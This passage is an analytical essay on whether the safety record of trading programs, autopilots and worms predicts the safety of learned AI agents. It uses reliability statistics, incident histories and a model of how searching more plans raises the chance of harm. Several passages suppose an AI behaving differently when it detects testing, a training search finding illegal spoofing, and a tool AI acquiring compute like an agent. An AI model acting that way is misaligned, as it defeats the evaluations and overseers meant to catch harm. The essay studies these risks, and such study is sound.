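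The bound then stops falling at 0.1%, however many trials the new system passes, because the assessor has never said that the old system's failure rate might be below 1 in 1,000, and the new system may only match it. To lower the bound further, she has to say more about the old system, for example by giving some probability that it has no faults. So detailed knowledge of the old system is still useful, but mostly in combination with trials of the new one.

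### Where the confidence comes from

Littlewood and his co-authors knew of no case in which anyone had estimated *c*, but they suggested several ways to do it. If the new system is the old one with a bug fixed, the assessor can look up how often such fixes have made software worse. If engineers keep the old system and add an independent safety monitor, the combination should fail only where the old system would have failed anyway. In that case *c* can be very high, though still below 1 because adding the monitor may introduce a new fault.

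A learned agent that replaces a rule-based trading program doesn't inherit the program's decisions, so it may fail in ways the program would not. Statistics on bug fixes don't cover a change this large. A fund could move closer to the monitor case by keeping the old program's limits on outgoing orders, which would then restrict the agent too.

### When the new system is certainly no worse

Littlewood and colleagues show that using the old system's distribution as the prior for the new one is optimistic, even if the assessor is sure that the new system is no worse.

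Suppose an old system is equally likely to be excellent, failing once in a million demands, or terrible, failing once in ten (the numbers are invented). If the old system is excellent, so is the new one. If the old system is terrible, the new one is mediocre and fails once in a thousand demands. The new system is therefore at least as good as the old one in both cases.

Suppose a new system is either excellent or mediocre, and it handles 100 demands without failing. A mediocre system would do this about nine times out of ten, so the correct expectation is still close to 5 failures in 10,000 demands. In the old distribution of failure rates, the alternative to an excellent system is a terrible one, which would almost never handle 100 demands without failing. Someone who uses that distribution would therefore conclude that the new system must be excellent and expect about 4 failures in a million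 demands, which is more than a hundred times too low.

Improving a bad system can therefore make its remaining faults harder to find. The effect is usually smaller than in this example. In one case from the paper, the assessor expects the old system to fail about once in 1,000 demands, and the worst case after 100,000 failure-free demands is roughly three times what the old distribution would give. But using the old distribution can still understate the risk, which is the error a careful assessor wants to avoid. Even if superhuman trading agents were certainly no worse than trading programs, a fund should not use the programs' distribution as its starting point for testing an agent.

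### A self-driving car in new conditions

The same mathematics applies when an old system moves to a new environment. With Ariane 5's guidance software, for example, engineers wrongly believed that the new environment was no more demanding than the old.

Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, work through a milder case, a self-driving car that stays in the same city but goes from winter to summer driving. They count experience in scenarios, which are short sequences of events in traffic. Their example assumes that:

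- the assessor is 80% confident, for each season, that the car fails at most once in 10,000 scenarios;
- she is 90% confident that summer is no worse than winter, because adverse scenarios make up 14% of winter driving and 9% of summer driving;
- she wants to claim that the car fails at most once in 1,000 summer scenarios;
- the car has completed 200 summer scenarios without failing.

Without any winter record, the assessor's worst-case confidence in the claim is 0.844. With 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios, it rises to about 0.899. According to the paper, those 1,000 old scenarios can stand in for about 120 new ones. More winter driving would add little, because the assessor's assumptions limit how high her confidence can go.

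These figures call for some caution because the paper is short and omits its proof, and the formula that Salako and colleagues published for the same kind of assumptions gives a smaller rise, from about 0.83 to about 0.85. On either calculation, the old record helps only a little.

The car example is also easier than the trading agent, because only the setting changes. The car keeps its sensors and software, and the assessor can compare the seasons using weather and traffic statistics. The paper leaves changes to the car itself for future work. A fund that replaces a program with a learned agent changes the system, and it has no comparable statistics to show that the agent is no worse than the program. The fund's old record would presumably carry over at a worse rate than eight to one.

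*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) considers a new version of a car. It starts with an assessor who is 90% confident that the original car is a hundred times safer than a human driver. After 69 million miles without a death, she can be 95% confident that it is at least as safe as a human. The company then updates the car. If she is certain that the update made it no worse, it needs no further testing. If she is 99% confident, it needs about 19 million more miles without a death, and if she is 80% confident, about 170 million.

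That last figure is more than twice what the original car needed because her strong initial confidence was in the original car. She has said only that the updated one is probably no worse.

Beyond a certain point, extra miles driven by the old version increase, rather than reduce, the number of miles the new version has to drive. As the old version's record improves, the worst case increasingly becomes one in which the old version is superb and the new one isn't, a possibility the assessor never ruled out. This result comes largely from assuming the worst, but a system with a very good record is also harder to match, so a long record can make it less plausible that the replacement is "no worse".

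### Counting kinds of system

The calculations so far involve one old system and one new one. The historical argument cites several kinds of automation, which should make it stronger. We can use a hierarchical model to calculate how much stronger.

Suppose each class of system has its own rate of serious failure, and the logarithms of these rates follow a bell curve around a common average with standard deviation τ. Logarithms are easier to work with here because the rates differ by multiples. If τ is ln 10, or about 2.3, a class one standard deviation above the average fails ten times as often as a class at the average.

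Suppose we know the failure rates of *k* classes perfectly and want to predict the rate of a new one. The new class will differ from the average, which contributes a variance of τ². We also have to estimate the average from only *k* classes, which contributes τ²/*k*. The total variance of the prediction is τ²(1 + 1/*k*).

For the three classes in the historical argument (trading programs, autopilots and worms) and τ = ln 10, the variance is about 7.1 and the standard deviation about 2.7. This gives a 95% range from about 1/180 of the average to about 180 times the average. If the three old classes averaged one serious failure per 100,000 years of operation, the new class could have anywhere from one every 550 years to one every 18 million years.

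| Classes known perfectly | Standard deviation of the prediction | 95% range, as a factor either way |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.3 | 590 |
| 3 | 2.7 | 180 |
| 10 | 2.4 | 110 |
| Unlimited | 2.3 | 90 |

The formula depends on the number of distinct kinds of system, not the number of machines, and even the number of kinds has a limited effect. We would learn more about autopilots from another million flights, but the result wouldn't change, because the model already treats their failure rate as known exactly. For predicting a new kind of system, the historical argument therefore rests on about three cases rather than the millions it seems to rest on.

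The model makes the argument look stronger than it is in one respect. None of the three classes has caused a catastrophe, so their records give only an upper limit on their rates of catastrophe, not the exact rates.

A defender of premise 3 should dispute τ rather than *k*. If failure rates typically differ between classes by a factor of two instead of ten, three classes are enough to predict the new one's rate to within a factor of about five, which would be a useful forecast. But the defender would need evidence that failure rates vary so little between kinds of automation, and that the new class comes from the same population as the old ones, which is a weaker form of premise 3.

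### Lessons from medical trials

Medical statisticians have studied the same problem for decades, because they want to use patients from earlier trials in place of some new ones. The power prior counts each old patient as a fixed fraction of a new patient. The meta-analytic-predictive prior is the prediction for the next trial from a hierarchical model fitted to the old trials.

The second method matches the formula above. Weber, Hemmings and Koch (2018), in *How to use prior knowledge and still give new data a chance?*, give the predictive variance from a single old trial as 2τ² plus that trial's sampling error. If the old trial is so large that its sampling error is negligible, the variance reduces to 2τ², which is τ²(1 + 1/*k*) with *k* = 1.

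The power prior, by contrast, counts each old scenario as a fixed fraction of a new one. At 12%, 1,000 old scenarios are worth 120 new ones, as in the self-driving example, but a million are worth 120,000. A long enough old record therefore outweighs any amount of new evidence. Someone who says the record of past automation should be "discounted" may mean this kind of discount, which is too weak when the doubt is about whether the old cases are relevant at all.

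A hierarchical model limits the influence of the old data. In *Bounds for the weight of external data in shrinkage estimation*, Röver and Friede (2020) combine a new study of 25 patients with an old one of 400. If both studies measured the same thing, the new study would get about 6% of the weight in estimating its own result. Once the model allows for differences between studies, the new study gets at least 29% of the weight, and 63% in an example where the two results disagree sharply. They conclude that fears of old data outweighing new data are largely unwarranted.

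Weber and colleagues are less reassuring, since they find that the conclusions depend heavily on what the statistician assumes about τ. They also describe two trials of omeprazole for indigestion, which the same company ran in different regions with almost identical protocols. In one, 42.5% of patients on the drug got complete relief, against 26.0% on placebo. In the other, the figures were 33.7% and 30.5%, so the drug hardly seemed to work. If trials this similar can give such different results, it would be rash to assume a small τ for autopilots and trading agents.

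Borrowing old data works when the old cases are alike. *Applying historical data in a nonlinear mixed-effects model* found past studies of insulin in rats so consistent that researchers could reuse their data and run new studies with fewer control animals. But the researchers learned this from a series of very similar studies.

τ is hard to estimate from only a few old cases, as Rhodes, Turner and Higgins (2015) point out in *Predictive distributions were developed for the extent of heterogeneity in meta-analyses*. They got around the problem by using 6,492 earlier meta-analyses to measure how much studies typically differ. If a regulator of trading agents had to estimate τ from three kinds of automation alone, and the three observed rates had a standard deviation of ln 10, the usual correction for so few cases would widen the 95% range from a factor of 180 to about 90,000.

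### Two classes

A hierarchical model assumes that the new system comes from the same population as the old ones, which critics of premise 3 doubt. Medical statisticians also have a remedy for this. *Bayesian Random‐Effects Meta‐Analysis of Aggregate Data on Clinical Events* describes a "robust" prior, which mixes the prediction from old trials with a vague alternative in case the old trials are a poor guide.

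A simple model of the historical argument sorts systems into two classes. Let *s* be the probability that the new system belongs to the same class as the old ones. If it does, it has their low probability of catastrophe, *a*, and otherwise it has some other probability, *b*. The overall probability of catastrophe is then *sa* + (1 − *s*)*b*.

Suppose *a* is one in a million per year, *b* is 1% per year and *s* is 90%. The overall probability is then about 0.1% per year, and nearly all of it comes from the second term, (1 − *s*)*b*. Making the old record a thousand times better would barely change that total, while raising *s* to 99% would cut it to about 0.01%.

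The old record can't raise *s* by itself. By Bayes' theorem, evidence raises the probability of a hypothesis only when the evidence is more likely if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. Decades of uneventful flights on autopilot are just as likely whether or not a trading agent built later belongs to the same class as autopilots, because nothing about the agent affected those flights. They are evidence about *a*, not *s*. Salako and colleagues prove a similar result for replacements. If the chance that the new system is no worse than the old one doesn't depend on how reliable the old one is, failure-free runs of the old system leave that chance unchanged.

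Trials of the new system can raise *s*. Suppose *s* starts at 50%, a system from the old class would almost never fail, and one from the other class would fail in 1% of trials. After 100 trials without a failure, *s* is about 73%, and after 500 it is above 99%. It can also fall. In *Bayesian dynamic borrowing in group-sequential design for medical device studies*, the weight on the old studies averages 50% when the new patients do as well as the old ones, and drops quickly when they don't. These updates assume that the system behaves the same way in trials as it will in service, which may not be true if it can tell when it is being tested.

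Evidence about causes can also raise *s*. This is the bridging evidence in the three-part test, such as proof that the same safeguards stop both the agent's orders and the old program's. A tally of how often earlier new kinds of automation turned out to be no worse than the kinds they replaced can raise *s* too. A defender of premise 3 could fairly use this historical record, but it covers replacements, which are far fewer than flights and trades, and someone still has to decide which past replacements resemble this one.

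### What the models assume

The reliability calculations above all assume that each demand fails independently and with the same probability. A trading agent would probably break this assumption, because its bad days would tend to cluster when the market changes. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, cite work showing that even small departures from independence can matter a great deal.

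The calculations also depend on what operators recorded. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) describes a car's safety monitor that can fail by braking for nothing or by missing a real danger. If the log shows only that the monitor failed, not how, an assessor who tries to use the data cautiously can still reach a dangerously optimistic conclusion. The record of past automation is often even less detailed, since "no catastrophe so far" omits near misses.

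The more common complaint is that the method is too pessimistic. In the first example, it gets 5% by assuming that the new system, if worse, fails every time, which hardly anyone believes about a real replacement. The 2025 paper acknowledges that such worst-case priors don't represent what the assessor thinks, and shows that the results approach those of ordinary Bayesian inference as she specifies her beliefs in more detail. Littlewood and his co-authors accept that their bounds may be too conservative to use directly in a safety case. They recommend using the bounds to check more optimistic models, to reveal how much confidence in the new system those models implicitly require.

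This complaint is fair. If the assessor could also establish that the new system is at most ten times worse than the old one, then with *p* = 0.0001 and 95% confidence, the bound would fall from about 0.05 to about 0.00015, which is only 1.5 times the old system's failure probability. For a bug fix, the record of past bug fixes might justify such a limit. For a superhuman trading agent, the limit would have to come from whatever restricts the damage it can do, such as a cap on its positions that it cannot change.

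## What trading programs, autopilots and worms could and could not do

Outside limits on past automation included pilots, trading halts, regulators and the engineers who patch vulnerable computers. Past automation also had inside limits, because a program could take only the actions that somebody had written into it. A learned system can inherit outside limits, such as a cap on a trading agent's positions, which works however the agent chooses its trades. It does not inherit the inside limits, because nobody writes its behaviour by hand. How much of the safety record applies to learned systems therefore depends partly on which limits produced it.

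### Trading programs

Most of the older trading programs did one of two jobs. An execution program splits a large order into many small ones so that the sale doesn't push the price down. A market-making program offers to buy at one price and to sell at a slightly higher one, and earns the difference. Because a sudden fall in price could wipe out those earnings, its rules set a low limit on its holdings and make it sell when it reaches that limit.

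On 6 May 2010, rules of both kinds interacted badly. MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) summarizes the joint report by the two US market regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC). At 2:32 p.m., a mutual fund company started an execution program to sell 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. The program was set to sell at 9% of the volume traded over the previous minute, regardless of price, and it sold all the contracts in 20 minutes. For an earlier sale of this size, the company had combined manual trading with programs that also considered price and time, and the first 75,000 contracts had taken more than five hours to sell.

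The rule made sense only if heavy trading meant plenty of buyers. But many of the buyers were high-frequency traders, firms whose programs trade in fractions of a second and hold very little. They soon began reselling the contracts to each other. In 14 seconds they traded more than 27,000 contracts, while their combined holdings grew by only about 200. The reselling raised the volume, so the execution program sold faster.

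The program's own sales could make it sell faster. Nine per cent is about one eleventh, so if each contract it sold led to more than about eleven contracts of trading, including its own sale, the program would sell more every minute even if no other investor wanted to sell. The fall stopped after the exchange's software halted futures trading for five seconds, and the stock exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at absurd prices.

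*The Flash Crash*, a study of the exchange's records, found that high-frequency traders traded on the day of the crash as they had on the previous three days, with high volume and small holdings. It concluded that they did not cause the crash. If so, the traders took part in the crash by following the same rules they had followed on three ordinary days. The market around them had changed, so a longer record of ordinary days would not have revealed the problem.

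The failure at Knight Capital on 1 August 2012 was a plainer mistake. Knight was a broker that handled about 10% of all trading in US-listed shares. One of its programs, a router, received customers' "parent" orders and sent smaller "child" orders to the exchanges until it had filled each parent. According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), it went wrong in several steps:

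1. In 2003, Knight stopped using a function called Power Peg but left its code in the router.
2. In 2005, Knight moved the counter that told Power Peg when a parent order was full, and did not test Power Peg again.
3. In July 2012, Knight wrote new code that reused the on-switch for Power Peg. A technician copied the new code to seven of the router's eight servers and missed the last one.
4. On 1 August, orders for the new function reached the eighth server and switched Power Peg on. Without its counter, it kept sending child orders for parents that were already full.

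In about 45 minutes, Knight Capital's order router turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades. In 37 stocks, Knight's trading made up more than half the volume and the price moved by more than 10%. Knight lost over $460 million and merged with a rival within a year.

Knight's staff had a chance to prevent this. Before the market opened, an internal system sent them 97 emails with the error "Power Peg disabled", but they generally did not read such messages. The unwanted shares piled up in an account with a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected that limit to any system that could block orders. The SEC already required brokers to have automatic controls that could do this. Knight had been breaking that rule for over a year, and the SEC (2013) brought its first case under the rule only after the loss.

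Both programs had tight inside limits. The execution program could only sell the contracts on its list, and Knight's router could only send orders. Neither could borrow more money or hide what it was doing. The outside limits were less consistent. In 2010, the five-second halt worked, but the circuit breakers meant to stop the whole US stock market never triggered. Regulators then added a five-minute pause for any covered stock whose price moved 10% within five minutes. So markets have survived trading programs partly because people kept changing the rules after accidents.

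Trading has no equivalent of the airline accident rate. Nobody counts all the faulty orders that brokers caught in time or quietly paid for, so the public record is mostly investigations into losses too big to hide.

### Autopilots

An autopilot is a feedback controller. To hold an aircraft at a chosen altitude, it measures the current altitude, subtracts it from the target and moves the control surfaces to reduce the difference. It then measures again, many times a second. In a simple version, the rule for how far to pitch the nose up is:

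pitch command = *K*₁ × (target altitude − current altitude) − *K*₂ × climb rate

The first term pushes the aircraft towards the target, and the second slows it as it approaches so that it doesn't overshoot. Engineers choose *K*₁ and *K*₂, often with different values for different speeds and altitudes. Because they know the rule, they can calculate how the aircraft will respond anywhere in its flight envelope, the range of speeds, altitudes and angles for which they designed it. Nobody can do this for the 2010 sell program, because its effect depended on other traders, who, unlike air, can change their strategy in response.

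Before certifying an airliner, regulators expect any failure that would destroy it to have about a one-in-a-billion chance of occurring per flight hour. For software that could cause such a failure, the standard DO-178C requires engineers to trace every requirement to the code that implements it and to test every decision in the code. Test pilots also deliberately make the autopilot fail during cruise and typically wait about three seconds before responding, to check that an inattentive crew could still recover.

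An autopilot usually disconnects and hands control back to the pilots when its sensors disagree or when conditions fall outside the range it was designed for. This limits what the autopilot can do wrong, but leaves the pilots to handle the hardest cases. In June 2009, ice blocked the speed sensors on an Air France Airbus over the Atlantic. The autopilot disconnected as designed, and the crew then stalled the aircraft, killing all 228 people on board. A count of autopilot malfunctions would exclude this crash, even though the handover contributed to it.

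Boeing's *Statistical Summary of Commercial Jet Airplane Accidents* (2026) lists 36 accidents in 33.1 million departures in 2025, or about one per million. Three were fatal, or about one per 11 million departures. The list leaves out Air India Flight 171, which crashed in June 2025 and killed 260 people, because an international study group had classed the cause as unknown. Including that flight raises the fatal accident rate to about one per 8 million departures. Over the longer term, the fatal accident rate still fell, and was 60% lower in 2016–2025 than in the decade before.

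But these figures cover aviation as a whole, not autopilots specifically. Of the 36 accidents, ten were tail strikes on landing, when a pilot is usually flying by hand, and eight happened to parked aircraft. Only one description mentions an autopilot. It disconnected on a United Airlines flight, and the aircraft then changed altitude abruptly, seriously injuring someone. The low accident rate also reflects trained crews, air traffic control, maintenance and the practice of investigating every crash, so it supports a conclusion only about autopilots used with those safeguards.

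The two 737 MAX crashes show how much harm a narrow function can do when it has too much control. The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward, and they tended to push the nose up at steep angles. The Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) compensated by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down. It worked only when the pilots were flying by hand, with the autopilot off.

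Boeing first designed MCAS to move the stabiliser by up to 0.6 degrees at a time, then raised the limit to 2.5 degrees during development. MCAS read only one of the aircraft's two angle sensors, and it could activate again a few seconds after a pilot had corrected it. On both flights, that sensor wrongly indicated that the nose was far too high, so MCAS kept pushing the nose down. Boeing had assumed that pilots would recognise the problem and respond within about four seconds, but had not described MCAS in their manuals.

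MCAS did what its programmers had written, so restricting a program to written actions protects people only if those actions are safe when the inputs are wrong. Boeing's redesign tightened the limits inside MCAS, which now compares both sensors, activates only once per event and cannot overpower a pilot pulling on the control column.

By Boeing's figures, the 737 MAX has had 0.27 fatal hull losses (crashes that kill someone and destroy the aircraft) per million departures, compared with 0.08 for the previous generation of 737s. Both of the MAX's losses came in its first two years of service. The MAX had the same maker and much of the same design as earlier 737s, but a regulator who had judged it by their record would have expected it to be much safer than it was.

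### Worms

A worm picks another computer and sends it data that exploits a flaw, which lets the worm run a copy of itself there. The worm and its copy then repeat these steps. Its programmers write both the exploits and the rule for picking targets.

Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released the first worm to spread widely on the internet in November 1988. He meant it to spread quietly, so it checked whether each computer already had a copy. He expected administrators to block it by faking the presence of a copy, so he made it install another one anyway one time in seven. Like the 9% in the sell program, this rate was badly chosen. It was so high that computers filled up with copies until they stopped working.

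The Slammer worm of January 2003 was much simpler and faster. *Inside the Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) describes a program of 376 bytes, about as long as a short paragraph. It exploited one flaw in Microsoft's database software and sent itself to random internet addresses without waiting for replies. CAIDA, the internet research group where Moore worked, measured a doubling time of about 8.5 seconds in the first minute. At that rate, one infected computer becomes 75,000 in about 16 doublings, or a little over two minutes. Code Red, a 2001 worm that doubled every 37 minutes, would take about ten hours.

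The Slammer worm slowed down once its own traffic had clogged the network, but it still reached over 90% of vulnerable computers within ten minutes. Many sites blocked its traffic within the hour. Moore and colleagues found that this eased the congestion but did not limit the spread, because almost every vulnerable computer already had the worm. A patch that Microsoft had released six months earlier protected everyone who had installed it.

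Slammer's author also made programming mistakes. An error in the random number generator limited each copy of the worm to some of the internet's addresses. The error hardly mattered, because different copies started from different numbers and together reached the rest. A fault that limits each copy is therefore a weak safeguard when there are thousands of copies.

Researchers discovered the Stuxnet worm in 2010, and analysts widely attribute it to the United States and Israel. It spread through USB sticks and local networks but did damage only when it found Siemens controllers running the kind of equipment that spun uranium centrifuges at Natanz in Iran. It then changed the centrifuges' speed until they broke. One version recorded normal sensor readings and played them back to the operators during the attack. Its developers limited each infected USB stick to infecting three computers and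 set the worm to stop spreading after 24 June 2012. The security company Symantec counted infected computers and found that the worm had still spread far beyond Iran. The Institute for Science and International Security, a research group in Washington, estimated the physical damage from the number of centrifuges Iran replaced.

NotPetya did the most economic damage. Hackers from Russian military intelligence released it in June 2017 through an update to accounting software that most companies operating in Ukraine used for their taxes. From there, it used a leaked tool from the US National Security Agency to break into unpatched computers, collected passwords from their memory, and used those to enter computers that did have the patch (Crosignani, Macchiavelli and Silva, 2020, *Pirates without Borders*). Patching a computer was therefore not enough to protect it from NotPetya, though it would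 have been enough against Slammer. NotPetya looked like ransomware (software that locks files and demands payment), but the hackers had kept no way to unlock the files.

| Worm | Ways in | Reach | Damage estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morris, 1988 | Flaws in Unix programs, guessed passwords | About 6,000 computers, a rough guess | $200 to over $53,000 per site, according to a US appeals court |
| Slammer, 2003 | One flaw in database software | At least 75,000 computers | No total from Moore and colleagues, who mention cancelled flights and failed cash machines |
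| Stuxnet, found 2010 | USB sticks, several unpatched Windows flaws | About 100,000 computers | About 1,000 centrifuges |
| NotPetya, 2017 | Software update, leaked tool, stolen passwords | Companies and government offices worldwide | Over $10 billion, according to the White House |

The NotPetya figures are the most detailed of these but are still uncertain. The $10 billion figure comes from a White House assessment reported in a WIRED article, which Xanni (2018) quotes. Crosignani and colleagues list eight large companies with combined losses of about $1.8 billion, and estimate that those companies' customers lost another $7.3 billion because they couldn't get supplies. *Biggest cyberattack ever caused $15 billion loss to customers* (Roland, 2020) reported that an earlier version of the study put the customers' losses at $15 billion. Estimates of direct losses also vary. For the drug company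 Merck, Crosignani and colleagues give $670 million, while WIRED's list, on the magazine site Zinio, gives $870 million.

All these totals were small enough for existing institutions to absorb. Ten billion dollars was about 0.01% of world economic output that year. The shipping company Maersk reinstalled 4,000 servers and 45,000 PCs in ten days while handling about 80% of its usual volume by hand. Customers of the affected companies drew on savings and bank credit, which let them keep investing and employing people. Customers with fewer alternative suppliers lost more, so some of the protection came from being able to buy elsewhere.

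### Scoring the old systems

The table scores hand-written systems of each kind. "Weak" means that a system had the feature only in a limited form or people had to supply it.

| Kind of system | Open-ended search | Adaptivity | Speed | Strategic competence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trading programs | None | Weak | Strong | Weak |
| Autopilots | None | None | Weak | None |
| Worms | None | Weak | Strong in some | Weak |

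**Open-ended search.** None of these systems searched an open-ended range of plans. The sell program used a formula to choose a quantity, and an autopilot chooses how far to move a few control surfaces. Slammer picked from about four billion addresses, but it sent the same packet to all of them, so it had only one plan. NotPetya worked through a few methods of entry that its developers had supplied. Knight's router is the hardest case, because nobody at the firm expected what it did. But its behaviour came from faulty code on the server, which anyone there could have read and a test would have exposed, rather than from an open-ended search.

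**Adaptivity.** The sell program reacted to trading volume, but its rule stayed the same all afternoon. Trading programs score "weak" because people changed their rules, as when Knight's staff altered the router's code in 2005 and 2012. Worms also score "weak" because copies of Stuxnet could update each other over a local network, but only with versions its developers had written. Certified airline autopilot software does not change itself in service. Some experimental autopilots did, such as the controller on the X-15 rocket plane, which adjusted its own settings in flight. One X-15 broke up in 1967, killing its pilot, after the controller began to oscillate and hampered his recovery from a spin.

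**Speed.** High-frequency programs can trade thousands of contracts before anyone has read a price, and the Slammer worm had done most of its spreading before anyone blocked it. Stuxnet worked over months. An autopilot makes corrections faster than a person could, but its engineers and certifiers limit how much harm it can do before a pilot takes over, so it scores "weak". That limit failed with MCAS, although the pilots still had minutes to respond.

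**Strategic competence.** Execution programs split their orders partly so that other traders won't notice them, and some trading programs look for signs of this splitting. Morris wrote his one-in-seven rule because he expected administrators to try a trick, and Stuxnet displayed false readings because its designers expected operators to watch their screens. In each case, a person made the prediction and programmed the response. If the operators at Natanz had gone to listen to the centrifuges, Stuxnet could not have come up with another deception. Autopilots do not predict how people will respond to them.

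The table's evidence on premise 3 is mixed. Past automation already had speed, and it had some adaptivity and strategic competence, so a critic can argue only that superhuman narrow AI has more of the latter two. Of the features in the table, only open-ended search was missing from trading programs, autopilots and worms alike.

### One class or three

The mechanisms suggest that autopilots, trading programs and worms avoided catastrophe for several different reasons. This weakens the best argument for treating "past automation" as a single class, which requires a shared cause. The argument is that the lack of a catastrophe among three very different kinds of automation could be stronger evidence than the same record among three similar kinds, because whatever kept such different systems within bounds may be general.

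Autopilots rarely cause harm because they apply fixed rules to well-understood physics, which engineers can analyse, and because pilots can take over. Trading programs cause harm more often, but exchanges can halt trading and cancel trades, and a firm that makes a large enough mistake runs out of money. None of these limits applied to worms. Nobody certified them, no operator could take over, and Slammer had done most of its spreading within ten minutes, which left little to stop. It did only modest damage, largely because its author wrote it only to spread.

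These systems also differ in how large their worst accident can be. The harm from a faulty autopilot on one aircraft usually ends with that aircraft, although a design fault like the one in MCAS can recur across a fleet. A trading program can disturb every market connected to its own, and a worm can reach any vulnerable computer on the network. Airline safety statistics are also measured per departure, and it isn't obvious how to convert a rate per departure into a rate per worm.

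All three kinds do share one limit, which is that people wrote the actions they could take. The execution program could not decide to spread a rumour, and Slammer could not look for a second flaw when it reached a patched computer. If this limit is what prevented catastrophe in every case, the three kinds do form a real class, but a learned optimizer falls outside it. If outside institutions prevented most of the harm, they could also protect against a new system, but then the relevant record is that of each institution. For example, an airline's excellent record with pilots on board is weak evidence of how well an exchange can stop a bad trader.

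### Software built to do harm

Worms also differ from the other two kinds in purpose. Autopilots and trading programs are products whose makers try to prevent harm, so their accidents are evidence of how often such efforts fail. People who write worms mostly want them to get into computers where they don't belong, and the people who wrote Stuxnet and NotPetya wanted to cause damage. Including worms in an estimate of how often products fail would therefore mix deliberate attacks with accidents.

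Worms are more useful as evidence about outside limits, and they give the historical argument some support. Skilled people have designed software to break things, and the governments and companies that faced it have recovered each time. A product that causes harm by accident would usually be easier to handle than a deliberate attack. Someone who expects a single faulty trading agent to bring down the economy should explain why it would do more damage than NotPetya.

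But part of the reason for these recoveries is that the worms' creators did not try to do more damage. Moore and colleagues write that Slammer's effects would probably have been far more severe if it had carried a malicious payload or attacked more common software. They add that a more sophisticated worm could have stopped scanning once it had infected every vulnerable computer, then stayed dormant and unnoticed on more than 75,000 machines. Stuxnet's creators were targeting a few specific machines. NotPetya's were targeting Ukraine, which suffered about 80% of the damage, according to an estimate by the security company ESET reported in Axios' *White House confirms NotPetya malware was Russian military operation* (2018). The record therefore doesn't show how institutions would cope with a worm designed to do as much damage as possible everywhere.

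Worms were also the only one of the three that routinely kept running after their makers lost control of them. A pilot can disconnect an autopilot and a broker can shut down a server, but a worm runs on other people's computers. When Morris saw that his worm was spreading far too fast, he and a friend sent an anonymous message explaining how to stop it. The network was so clogged that the message arrived too late to help.

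## Open-ended search: finding actions nobody listed

People wrote the actions of the old trading programs, autopilots and worms by hand. A learned optimizer's actions come from training, which can find behaviour that nobody thought of beforehand. This is a great advantage when the engineers don't know how to do the job well themselves, but it also means that nobody can read through the system's possible actions before using it.

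### Procedures and searches

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom considers whether developers could avoid the dangers of AI agents by building "tool AI", software that does a job on request and has no goals of its own. Ordinary software works like this because programmers figure out how to do the task and write down the steps. As AI improves, programmers can leave more of that work to the machine. In the extreme case, they supply only a test of success, and the machine searches until it finds something that passes.

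Bostrom sees two ways an open-ended search could go wrong. The search may return a solution that passes the test but that nobody wanted. A sophisticated enough search may also involve planning how to carry out the search, including how to get more computing power, and the tool then behaves much like an agent.

In one of his examples, an unexpected solution came from a simple evolutionary search, which has no intelligence and just makes random changes to designs and keeps the best. Researchers used it to produce an oscillator, a circuit whose output rises and falls regularly, but withheld a component that they thought an oscillator needed. The search produced a working circuit anyway, and the researchers eventually found that it was acting as a radio and picking up signals from nearby computers. Although the task was extremely narrow, the solution relied on equipment elsewhere in the room.

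In trading, open-ended search could find an illegal strategy. The execution program of May 2010 sold its 75,000 contracts by one rule and could do nothing else. Suppose a fund instead trains an agent in a simulated market and scores it on the money it raises from such a sale. This goal is as narrow as the old program's, but the agent has many more ways to pursue it. Selling slowly would score well, but the agent might score better by placing large buy orders to push the price up, then cancelling them before anyone can accept. This tactic, called spoofing, is illegal in the United States, but the ban doesn't affect the agent's training unless someone builds it into the simulation or the score.

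Most of this search happens during training. Once the fund connects the agent to a real exchange, the agent may follow a fixed policy (a rule for choosing actions) and search no further. But training has already selected that policy over a very large number of alternatives.

### One plan in 100,000

Searching through more plans can make a system more likely to do harm. Suppose that one candidate plan in 100,000 is harmful, and that every harmful plan scores higher than every harmless one. A system examines *n* randomly chosen plans and carries out the highest-scoring one. It does harm if at least one of the *n* plans is harmful, which has probability 1 − 0.99999ⁿ.

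| Plans examined | Chance of carrying out a harmful plan |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1% |
| 1,000 | 1.0% |
| 10,000 | 9.5% |
| 100,000 | 63% |
| 1,000,000 | 99.995% |

If the system that examines 100 plans runs once a day, with new plans each time, it has a 69% chance of getting through a year without doing harm. The system that examines a million plans will almost certainly do harm on its first day, although both systems have the same task and the same score, and choose from the same set of possible plans.

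A longer record from the weak system would help, but it would take a long time to build. To be 95% confident that a million-plan search has at most a 1% chance of doing harm, the operator would need to see the weak system examine about 300 million plans without finding a harmful one. At 100 plans a day, that would take one system about 8,200 years, or a thousand such systems running in parallel about eight years.

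So a searching system's record is best measured by how many different plans it has examined. Hand-written programs have a very short record by that measure, because a program that has followed the same rule for ten thousand days has tested only one plan.

These results depend on several assumptions. The most important is that harmful, high-scoring plans exist and the system can reach them. If it can't, searching a million plans is as safe as searching 100.

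The calculation also assumes that harmful plans score best. If harm were unrelated to the score, the winning plan would be harmful one time in 100,000, however long the search. For an intermediate case, suppose the scores of harmful and harmless plans follow bell curves of the same width, with harmful plans scoring one standard deviation higher on average. The winner is harmful about one time in 12,000 after a search of 100 plans and about one time in 1,200 after a search of a million, so searching ten thousand times as many plans makes harm only about ten times as likely. A critic of premise 3 who relies on the first table therefore needs a reason to think that harmful plans score much higher than harmless ones. The usual reason is that harm can be a shortcut when the damage falls on something the score leaves out.

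Another assumption is that nobody checks the plan before the system carries it out. Suppose a reviewer catches 99% of harmful plans, and the system offers its next-best plan after each rejection. A million-plan search finds about ten harmful plans, so there is still a 9.5% chance that one of them gets past the reviewer.

Finally, real training builds on earlier successes rather than picking plans at random. It can therefore reach a rare plan much sooner than the table suggests, or never reach it if all the steps on the way score badly.

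### What narrow searches have found

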